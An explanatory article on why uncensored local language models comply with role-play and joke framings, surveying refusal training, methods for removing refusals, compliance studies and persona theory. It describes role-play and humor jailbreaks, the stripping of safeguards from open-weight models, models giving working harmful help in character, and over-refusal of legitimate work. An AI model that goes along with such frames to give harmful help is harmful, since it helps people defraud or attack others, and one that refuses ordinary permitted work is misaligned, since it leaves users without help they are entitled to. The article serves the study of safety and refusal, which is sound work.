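# Why uncensored local language models follow role-play framings instead of refusing harmful requests

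## What is an uncensored local model?

An uncensored local model is a language model that runs on a person's own computer and rarely refuses a request. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text one piece at a time. The best-known ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on their makers' servers. Others are open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), so anyone can download, run and alter them.

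Suppose a user asks a model, "as a joke", to play a crooked accountant and give advice on hiding income from the tax office. A model with safety training, which is further training meant to make it decline harmful requests or answer them safely, will usually refuse, write a comic accountant with useless schemes, or steer towards lawful deductions. An uncensored model will usually play the accountant, and the advice it gives in character may be real. The joke is a role-play frame, meaning text around a request that presents it as fiction, a joke, a game or a part to play. How much resistance the frame has to overcome depends on how the model learned to answer requests and whether it was trained to refuse them.

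### From predicting text to answering requests

In the first stage of training, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

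Instruction tuning accounts for much of that change. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good answers. As before, training raises the probability of the next token, but it usually counts only the tokens in the answer, so the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users. It learns whatever the answers contain, including their tone, layout and any refusals.

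Developers often mix safety training into other stages, although it is usually described as the last step. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves safety material into mid-training, a late part of base-model training on selected text, and tests whether the effect survives later fine-tuning that contains no safety examples. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every training stage of a fully open family of models. They also blur the boundary between base model and assistant by including instruction data in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. After mid-training, the models train on instruction examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each one guides how its weights change. Building the base of the larger Olmo model took about 47 days on a large cluster,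 and everything afterwards took about nine.

Researchers disagree about how much the later stages add. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper, argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in the base stage and that later training mainly teaches it what style to answer in. Lambert rejects this for leading models, where reinforcement learning uses a growing share of the computing and teaches long chains of reasoning. For lighter recipes, though, Lambert accepts a related view, that later training mostly draws out what the base model already knows. The fine-tuning that hobbyists do on local models is light by this standard. So the crooked accountant's advice on hiding income very probably comes from the base model's training text, and teaching the model to refuse does not remove what it learned from that text.

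### A chat is a single text

A chat window shows two parties taking turns, but the model receives one continuous string of tokens. Software called a chat template builds this string and uses special tokens to mark where each party's words begin and end.

For the accountant request, the string might open with a marker for the system's turn, followed by the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user of a hosted service normally does not see. Next come a marker for the user's turn and the joke. The string ends with the assistant start, the fixed tokens that end the user's turn and come just before the model's first word. The model's whole task is to predict what comes next. It adds one token, reads the longer string, adds another, and continues until it produces a token that means "end".

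Training on huge numbers of strings in this format ties the assistant start to a particular way of speaking. The character (many papers say "persona") is the speaker whose words the model is predicting, and the default character is a helpful Assistant. Other text in the string can change the character. In one of Lambert's examples, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The assistant start is unchanged, but a pirate's answer is now the likely continuation. The crooked accountant is introduced in the same way, except that the instruction is in the user's turn. On a hosted service, the provider can place its own instructions above anything the user writes, but a person running a local model also writes the system prompt, or leaves it out.

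A base model has no such format. It has special tokens for the beginning and end of a text and few others, so a user who wants an answer has to write an opening that an answer would naturally follow.

### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is to add examples. Developers put harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, among the ordinary requests and answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training tries to make small as a weighted sum:

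$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $L_{\text{refuse}}$ measures how unlikely the model is to produce the example refusals to harmful requests, $L_{\text{answer}}$ does the same for good answers to harmless ones, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. A larger $\alpha$ makes the model safer but may make it less useful. One common side effect is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

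*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training data is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The rest of the data also matters. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, adds general instruction data because its safety data pairs short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on that data alone could easily learn to refuse short requests.

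Developers also choose what a good refusal looks like. The instructions for writing example answers in *Safety Mid-Training* call for some reasoning about the relevant policies and laws, then a clear refusal, then a legitimate alternative. In the accountant's case, the answer would be something like a polite no and an offer to explain allowable deductions.

Preference training shows the model a better answer and a worse one, whereas training on examples shows it only one right answer. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the model writes three answers to each harmful prompt. If they include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a training pair with the refusal as the preferred answer. Prompts that the model always refuses or always answers therefore yield no training pairs.

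Developers can use such pairs to adjust the weights directly, or they can first train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score $r$. Judges, who may be people or other language models, compare answers two at a time, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a refusal scores two points more than dishonest advice, the formula gives an 88% chance that a judge would prefer the refusal. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fixed rule can replace the reward model. One method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* uses such a rule, along with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. All this takes a lot of human work. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, describes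 "legions of workers" who teach the large companies' models when and how to refuse.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open-weight models to refuse using three methods: plain examples, examples with reasoning, and preferences. The training method, as well as the data, changed how the models computed a refusal. None of the methods produced refusal that was both spread widely through the network and easy to correct with small edits without reducing general ability.

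### Four kinds of model under one label

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, defines them as models that lack proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore generate harmful content. This definition doesn't cover how the models came to be that way, and people use the word "uncensored" for models with quite different histories.

A **base model** has not been trained to refuse requests or to answer them. If a prompt opens a scene with a crooked accountant, the model continues the scene. It may occasionally produce a refusal, because the text it learned from contains refusals.

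Some uncensored models are tuned on data from which refusals have been removed. The software engineer Eric Hartford explained a series of such releases in *Uncensored Models*, a blog post of 15 May 2023. Many open chat models of the time were trained on answers that their makers had collected from ChatGPT. These included refusals, so the new models learned when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford's example is a puzzle in which the user plays a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The recorded answer declines to assist in espionage, which is a plain case of over-refusing a role-play request. Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased" answers as possible and trained on the rest. The resulting models follow instructions but were tuned on few examples of refusing them.

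Hartford gave four reasons for the releases. American popular culture is not the only culture, and other groups should have models that fit their own values. Refusals interfere with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and with curiosity. A program on its owner's computer should do what the owner wants, as a toaster does. And anyone who wants to add their own rules needs an instruction-tuned model without somebody else's.

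The spy puzzle supports the second reason well. The fourth reason is technical and fair, since a base model lacks the refusals but doesn't follow instructions either. The toaster argument is weaker. Two days later Hartford published a rebuttal, written by GPT-4 on request, on the grounds that AI, unlike a toaster, can affect society at large. Hartford still thought the original argument was stronger. The objection is strongest when an answer helps the owner harm someone else, and Hartford partly conceded this in the original post by accepting that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. A reader commented that refusals are easy to spot, but whoever decides which answers are biased may only be adding their own bias.

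Some uncensored models began as ordinary safety-trained models, and someone later removed their refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts thousands of models in a group that includes both these and models tuned on filtered data. People remove refusals either by further training or by altering the weights directly. Both methods target the refusal behaviour in the weights and leave most of what the model learned earlier in place, so comparing a modified model with its original is useful to researchers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* separately classifies models trained on harmful material to make them better at producing it, an ability that removing refusals does not by itself add.

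**Models tuned for role-play.** These models are trained on examples that teach them to speak as a character other than the standard Assistant. An early one was Samantha, a companion that Hartford trained in 2023 on invented conversations. When asked about finding balance in its own existence, Samantha talks about managing its support for many people at once. Hartford told readers not to ask for an uncensored version, so a model can have a strong character and still have limits. Tuning for role-play need not involve deliberately removing refusals, though it may weaken them as a side effect. Such models are still called uncensored largely because many users want both role-play and an absence of refusals.

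A model can also be of more than one kind. For example, a developer can tune a model for role-play after someone else has removed its refusals, or merge two models into one. Users may not be able to tell from the model's name which of these was done.

### What running a model locally removes

Refusal is one of several safeguards on a hosted service. Hartford's March 2023 list of the parts needed to copy ChatGPT includes a system, separate from the model, that checks the model's output for undesired or illegal responses. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without that system.

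A downloaded model also has no filter on incoming requests, and its maker cannot withdraw access. By contrast, Anthropic screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a user's account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Local models work without an internet connection, as Michigan Public points out, so their developers cannot see what people ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the spread of open-weight models cannot be reversed. If a new kind of joke starts getting past a hosted model, its provider can retrain the model or add a filter for all users at once, but copies already on people's computers stay as they are.

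"Local" and "uncensored" are separate properties. Some companies sell access to uncensored models on their own servers, where they could still filter or log prompts and responses. Many people also run safety-trained models at home exactly as the makers released them. Such a model may well refuse the request to play a crooked accountant, but if it complies, no separate filter will block the response, and if it refuses, the user can replace it with a version that complies.

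## How often do uncensored models comply, and who uses them?

A user whose local model refuses a request can find thousands of uncensored models that mostly comply. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five ordinary safety-trained models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives a lower figure, 74.1%, from an earlier draft of Sokhansanj's paper.

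Nearly all the prompts were plain requests. Only three tried to get around safety training, and they did so in simple ways. In most cases these models no longer refuse, even without a role-play framing. So a model that plays a crooked accountant "as a joke" would probably have given the same advice, in a different voice, to someone who asked for it outright.

### Testing with plain requests

Sokhansanj chose models of various sizes from the main families. All of the models run on high-end home computers. Sokhansanj used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to draft the prompts, then edited them by hand. The prompts don't come from the best-known safety tests, because the makers of the uncensored models may have trained them on those questions.

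The 50 prompts cover harmful instructions, bias and stereotyping, attempts to get round safety training, misinformation, and conduct that European or Chinese rules restrict. More than half belong to the last group, and many readers would not call all of those harmful. One asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is a problem only under Chinese rules. The averages therefore mix serious requests with contested ones. The gap is wider for harmful instructions, which include scripts for online fraud. Ordinary models complied with almost none of these requests, while uncensored models complied with more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests for biased content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may not prioritize that kind.

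GPT-5 judged the answers. Partial and full help both counted as compliance, while refusals, errors and nonsense did not. Sokhansanj also labelled 300 answers by hand, and GPT-5's judgments of whether the model had complied matched those labels 99.7% of the time.

Compliance varied considerably within each group. One of the ordinary models, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. The uncensored models varied just as much, and size did not explain the differences. One with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) ranked sixth, ahead of many larger models.

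Some of the 20 uncensored models were not made from any of the five ordinary ones, so differences between model families could explain part of the gap. A cleaner test is to measure a single model before and after someone removes its refusals.

### Willingness and knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran that test on two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They made their own uncensored versions, either by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly, and measured compliance and knowledge separately.

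The researchers measured compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related science, which models rarely refuse because the questions are harmless in themselves. They counted whichever letter, A, B, C or D, was most probable as the model's first token as its answer. This method records an answer even when the model would have refused in writing, so refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

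Most of the original Llama-3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological weapons questions, although the 70-billion-parameter version complied much more often. After their refusals were removed, the models complied with up to 95%, but their biology scores hardly changed. Those scores varied with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Guessing would score about 25%.

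Safety training had made the models less willing to answer harmful requests but left their knowledge in place. Undoing that training could not have supplied the knowledge. Editing the weights directly involves no further training, and the harmful fine-tuning set contained just 51 examples, far too few to teach a model biology. Keeping dangerous material out of the training text would be a different kind of safeguard, because it is meant to keep models from learning the information.

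Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two measurements into a rough estimate of how much dangerous help a model would give:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}$$

A model that answers 85% of the science questions correctly scores about 0.03 if it complies with 4% of dangerous requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. A small model with 55% accuracy and the same 95% compliance scores only 0.52. The "safety gap" of the title is the difference between a model's scores before and after removal, and it widens as models grow. Most of the original models score below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer that tests only the version it releases will not see the risk growing.

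The formula is a proxy, as the researchers acknowledge. It estimates a model's knowledge from harmless questions, so it overstates the danger if the model does worse on dangerous ones. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than writing a plan that would work. Removing refusals can also weaken a model's other abilities. After fine-tuning, the models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. Direct editing made little difference to the trivia answers.

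*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more recent tests, which Anthropic ran in September 2026 on a far more capable model, the Chinese open-weight GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

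A model playing a crooked accountant might agree to help with tax evasion but give only useless advice, such as burying the cash. Another model might say that it cannot condone tax evasion and then explain in detail how to do it. A judge that checks only for the wording of a refusal will wrongly count the first answer as compliance and the second as a refusal. Both kinds of answer are more likely when a model responds in character.

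Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. One automated judge assessed whether a model had complied, and another assessed whether its answer was harmful. The two sets of scores were inconsistent, so a model could look safer or less safe depending on the judge. Changing the set of questions could also change the conclusion.

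Incoherent answers caused a different error. Some of the fine-tuning data was multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and models that had adapted too closely to this format began to answer everything that way, including the safety questions. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to detect harmful text, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter is no use to someone who wants harmful instructions. One Qwen model's harm score rose as its text became less coherent, so the increase reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

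Sokhansanj avoids this error by counting nonsense as non-compliance. This rule has the opposite weakness, because a model too damaged to write a sentence would be scored as perfectly safe. But only about 3% of the uncensored models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the rule can't have affected the results much. The choice of judge mattered more. When Sokhansanj replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B, it agreed with the hand labels on compliance only 68.3% of the time. Sokhansanj alone made the hand labels, so GPT-5's near-perfect agreement with them shows that it matched one person's judgement, which others might not share.

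Results also vary between fine-tuning runs, and even within one. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harm scores generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell. Both models with 8 billion parameters finished about as safe as they had started, so stopping early would have made fine-tuning on the same data look more harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Fraser and colleagues, which found that small changes in testing can shift safety scores substantially. One example is changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

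These problems are too small to cast doubt on a difference of 60 percentage points between uncensored and ordinary models, but they make small differences between uncensored models unreliable. In a test of 50 prompts, one different answer changes the compliance rate by two percentage points.

### Counting models and users

Estimates of how many uncensored models exist depend heavily on what researchers count. The three counts below come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, where a repository is a folder that usually holds one model.

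| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Repositories that match words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay", copies included | 8,608 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| | | Repackaged copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags that signal missing safeguards | More than 6,500 |

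The first total probably includes some role-play models whose makers did not intend to remove refusals. For the second, 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and discard the irrelevant ones, but nobody checked its sorting against human judgement. The last total is not evidence of a decline, because it comes from a narrower search.

According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after new software made refusals much easier to remove.

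Who uses these models is harder to establish. Sokhansanj found 43 million downloads of them by September 2025, compared with 38 million for a single popular safety-trained model, a small version of Qwen. Downloads don't show how many people use the models, because one enthusiast may try dozens, and anyone who runs a model on a newly rented machine has to download it again. The most common size is about 8 billion parameters, which takes up around 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. This suggests that the users are individuals with good home computers.

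Supply is concentrated, with five accounts providing 60.6% of the downloads. (The paper's abstract has "the top 5%", but its detailed results show that the figure is for the top five accounts.) Most suppliers appear to be individuals or small teams rather than companies.

Software built on uncensored models also suggests how people use them. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Another 92 offer sexual role-play or storytelling.

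The firm classed 25% of the applications as malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. That last criterion is broad enough to include some harmless material. The firm classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. A program that helps novelists write murder scenes would presumably fall into this group. Since the firm classed none of the applications as harmless, its figures don't show how much of the use is legitimate.

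Both kinds of evidence miss the most common private use, which is downloading a model and chatting with it at home. These counts therefore don't show what share of users want fiction, want help with a crime, or are just tired of being refused.

### Why copies outlast removal

Most people cannot run a large model in its original form, so volunteers compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which lets it run on an ordinary computer. They then upload the repackaged copies from their own accounts. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original. The copies come in several formats and spread to other sites.

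The people who remove refusals from models and the people who repackage the results are mostly different, and only 24% of the first group do both. If a site deletes an original, the copies stay up under other people's names, and anyone who has downloaded the model can upload it again. One large repackager's account, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The firm reports that copies of those models still circulate.

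A hosting site would affect far more of the supply by acting against a few repackagers than by pursuing the original makers one at a time. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, while 61% of the people who remove refusals have published only one model.

Hugging Face's rules do not clearly prohibit most uncensored models. The passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* prohibits content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to computer systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model that simply doesn't refuse requests is not obviously designed for either purpose.

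Hugging Face applies the rules unevenly. In early October 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other unrestricted models by the same developer stayed up, including one that the developer says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people advertise for cyber attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference. Even if it enforced the rules consistently, a developer might be able to avoid them by changing only a model's description.

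### The case for and against

Supporters often begin with over-refusal, which Hugging Face encountered after an AI agent broke into some of its systems in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

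The episode is good evidence for having a capable local model ready, but weaker evidence for uncensored models, because GLM-5.2 was the developer's official release and nobody had removed its refusals. Hugging Face also states that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Privacy isn't a reason to prefer an uncensored model either, since a safety-trained model run locally is just as private.

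Fiction offers a more direct argument for uncensored models. Novelists need villains, and a model that treats a murder scene as a request for advice on murder is little use to them. Hartford made this point when releasing early uncensored models. But the complaint is about refusing harmless requests, and a model could write a convincing poisoner without giving a recipe that works. This part of the dispute therefore depends heavily on how well a model can distinguish a request for a scene from a request for a working recipe.

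Some research needs models without refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues could not have measured the safety gap without making some, and security professionals may want to test an attack before a criminal tries it. In a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the developer of one program for removing refusals claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The developer has an obvious interest in saying so, and the mix of applications on GitHub neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help people who investigate security flaws, but also calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

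The evidence of misuse is strongest for cybercrime. The GitHub applications include some made for hacking and fraud, and the earlier study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* examined criminal use of uncensored models. Defenders of the models reply that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves. Woodward accepts this but distinguishes a criminal doing the work alone from a website offering the result to everyone. The difference matters most for people with bad intentions and little skill, who might never have managed to remove the refusals themselves.

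Terrorist use of local models is especially worrying because no provider can notice an attacker's questions or cut off access. Dombrowski and colleagues found that models without refusals will answer most questions about biological weapons and that larger models know more of the relevant science. This supports part of the worry, but it doesn't show that the answers would help an attacker more than other sources would. That remains a serious objection, particularly for small models, though it weakens as open-weight models become more capable.

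The clearest evidence of sexual abuse concerns image models. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises an investigation by AI Forensics, a group that examines AI systems. Seven of the nine image-editing tools the group tested on Hugging Face produced fake nude images, and the investigators did not need to bypass any safeguards. This is weak evidence about how language models behave, but it shows the harm that can follow when a site hosts permissive models with few checks.

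Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of removing safeguards outweigh the benefits, partly because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusal works inside models, told Stokel-Walker that he was "a bit torn" and wanted researchers to look for ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Sokhansanj likewise suggests models that people can adjust to their own values or their community's, so that fewer feel pushed towards a fully uncensored one. This would meet much of the demand from novelists and from people whom hosted models refuse for no good reason, but it would not satisfy those who, like Hartford, believe that a program on its owner's computer should do whatever the owner asks.

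## Why does a model play along with a joke or a story?

A language model plays along because it predicts what the speaker in a text would say next, and a joke or a story is evidence about who is speaking. An assistant is the most likely speaker after a plain question about tax, but a request to play a crooked accountant makes that character the most likely speaker, and a crooked accountant has no reason to refuse. In a safety-trained model, this change can turn a refusal into an answer. An uncensored model usually answers plain questions too, so role-play mostly changes the voice and content of its reply.

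### Predicting a character

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus, described a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds drew on this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and applied it to chat systems. A model's training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews. To predict such text well, the model must be able to continue a swindler's lines as well as a hero's.

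Unlike an actor, who studies a part in advance, a model never settles on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object but doesn't pick one at the start. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. In the same way, many characters remain possible at any point in a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. "Play a crooked accountant" leaves open whether the accountant is a bungler or a skilled fraudster, which the first few sentences of the reply may settle.

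Playing a part can also take skill. In another of their examples, someone prompts a base model to sell a car for more than it is worth. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model has to mislead the first about the car's age and the second about its mileage. Likewise, to play a crooked accountant convincingly, a model may need to know real ways to hide money, which is why advice given in character can work outside the story.

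Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model can produce disagreeable characters because its training text covers good and bad behaviour, and that none of these characters shows what the model is really like. Their paper is mainly about base models, however, and they were unsure how well this argument would hold after fine-tuning.

### How training creates a default character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to fine-tuned models. It proposes that a base model learns many characters, and that later training supplies evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example makes some versions of the Assistant more likely and others less. Cautious versions become more likely if the Assistant refuses harmful requests in the examples, and obliging versions do if it answers everything, as in the filtered data behind some uncensored models.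 Several versions remain possible after training, so the text of a conversation can still change how likely each one is.

In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, even though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had apparently learned a fact about the character and used it to play the part.

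Other evidence comes from inside models, where researchers have found features, or patterns of activity, that respond when people in the base training text are sarcastic or secretive. Strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. This is better evidence than human phrasing, such as Claude's reference to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, because a model could have copied the phrasing.

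Framing also matters during training. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The behaviour looks much the same in both cases, but it implies something different about the child's character.

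### A worked example

The character account can be written as a sum over the characters who might be speaking:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible reply and $c$ is a character. $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the text leads to that character, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that the character would give that reply. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on controlling the characters that models adopt, similarly separates selecting a persona from realising it. A model can select a persona well but realise it badly, for example by speaking as a crooked accountant but suggesting only useless schemes.

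To find the compliance rate, let $y$ stand for any reply that gives the harmful help. Suppose three characters might answer the tax question. A refuser complies 2% of the time, an obliging assistant 95% and the crooked accountant 98%. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Model and request | Weight of refuser | Weight of obliging assistant | Weight of accountant | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
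| Safety-trained, plain | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 7% |
| Safety-trained, framed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Uncensored, plain | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 90% |
| Uncensored, framed | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 96% |

With the frame, the safety-trained model's probability of complying is 0.40 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.98, or about 0.59. The frame raises this model's compliance by more than 50 percentage points because it takes weight from a character who nearly always refuses. In the uncensored model, most of the weight moves from one willing character to another, so compliance rises by only about 5 points. The uncensored model's replies still change a great deal, because the accountant gives about 82% of its compliant answers with the frame and none of them without it.

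Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, describes how a frame shifts the weights:

$$\frac{P(\text{accountant} \mid \text{request, frame})}{P(\text{refuser} \mid \text{request, frame})} = \frac{P(\text{accountant} \mid \text{request})}{P(\text{refuser} \mid \text{request})} \times \frac{P(\text{frame} \mid \text{accountant, request})}{P(\text{frame} \mid \text{refuser, request})}$$

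Suppose the safety-trained model makes the refuser 1,000 times as likely as the accountant after the plain request. The accountant's weight is then about 0.001, which the table rounds to zero. If the frame is 1,250 times as likely to come before the accountant's words as before the refuser's, the accountant's weight rises to 0.50, compared with 0.40 for the refuser. An explicit instruction to play someone is strong evidence about who speaks next, so it can outweigh a strong default.

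The sum is a rule of probability, so no experiment could refute it. But evidence could count against the claims that each character has a fairly steady compliance rate and that a frame works mainly by changing the weights. Both claims may be too simple. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, reserves the word "persona" for a stable, recognisable profile and allows that many characters a model plays may not have one. An accountant invented for a single joke might be helpful in one reply and useless in the next. A frame could also make the usual cautious Assistant more willing to answer, without any change of character. Compliance rates alone can't distinguish this from a change of character, because either could produce the same 59%.

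### A frame can reverse only a refusal that exists

A role-play frame can't remove a refusal if the model already answers the plain request. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied safety-trained models and compared only harmful requests that a model refused in plain form, because "roleplay can only reverse a refusal that exists". They sorted these requests by whether the model still refused them inside the frame, and measured harmful compliance separately.

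This puts a ceiling on what a frame can add:

$$\text{largest possible increase} = 100\% - \text{compliance with plain requests}$$

A frame can raise compliance by at most 26 percentage points in uncensored models that already comply with 74% of plain requests, compared with about 81 points in the ordinary models that Sokhansanj tested. The same joke can therefore appear to have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

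The ceiling applies to averages, so an uncensored model may still refuse a particular request until someone turns it into a story. Base models differ because they can fail to answer a request without refusing it, so a scene with a character about to answer can raise compliance even when there is no refusal to overcome.

Little direct evidence exists on how jokes and stories affect uncensored models. *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) found that putting harmful requests in a joking context usually made four open-weight models comply more often. One of the four had no safety training that Cisneros-Velarde knew of. Without the joke, it complied more often than the other three, at 22% to 36% depending on the question set. Joking versions raised its rate in eight of twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other four.

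Those uneven results fit the idea that a frame has less effect when there is less refusal to remove. But the model was still far below 100% compliance, so the results don't show what happens at the ceiling. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, is another weakness, because it was also one of the four models under test and had proved unreliable at judging compliance in Sokhansanj's research.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, did use a model whose safety training had been undone. They found that the rewordings that most weakened refusal in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the uncensored model's answers. Their scoring rule combines willingness and quality:

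$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues attributed the lower scores to reduced ability, because they assumed that rewording a request would not change how willing an uncensored model was to answer. They didn't measure its refusals separately, so a few extra refusals could account for some of the drop. But a second test supports their explanation, because the same rewordings also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions, which it had no reason to refuse.

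Many of the 37 rewordings had nothing to do with fiction, so the result may not apply to a simple joke, but it is a reason to doubt that a frame always makes an uncensored model more dangerous. If the model was already willing, an elaborate frame might only distract it. The cleanest test of the ceiling argument would be to give one model the same requests, plain and as jokes, before and after removing its refusals, but no one appears to have published such an experiment.

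### What "just joking" reveals about intent

The phrase "as a joke" is good evidence of the tone a user wants, but much weaker evidence of what the user will do with the answer, because a comedy writer and a tax evader can both easily type it. If a model refuses plain requests but answers joking ones, the tax evader has a reason to add the phrase, which makes it less informative. With an uncensored model, users gain nothing by pretending, so those who say they are joking may more often mean it.

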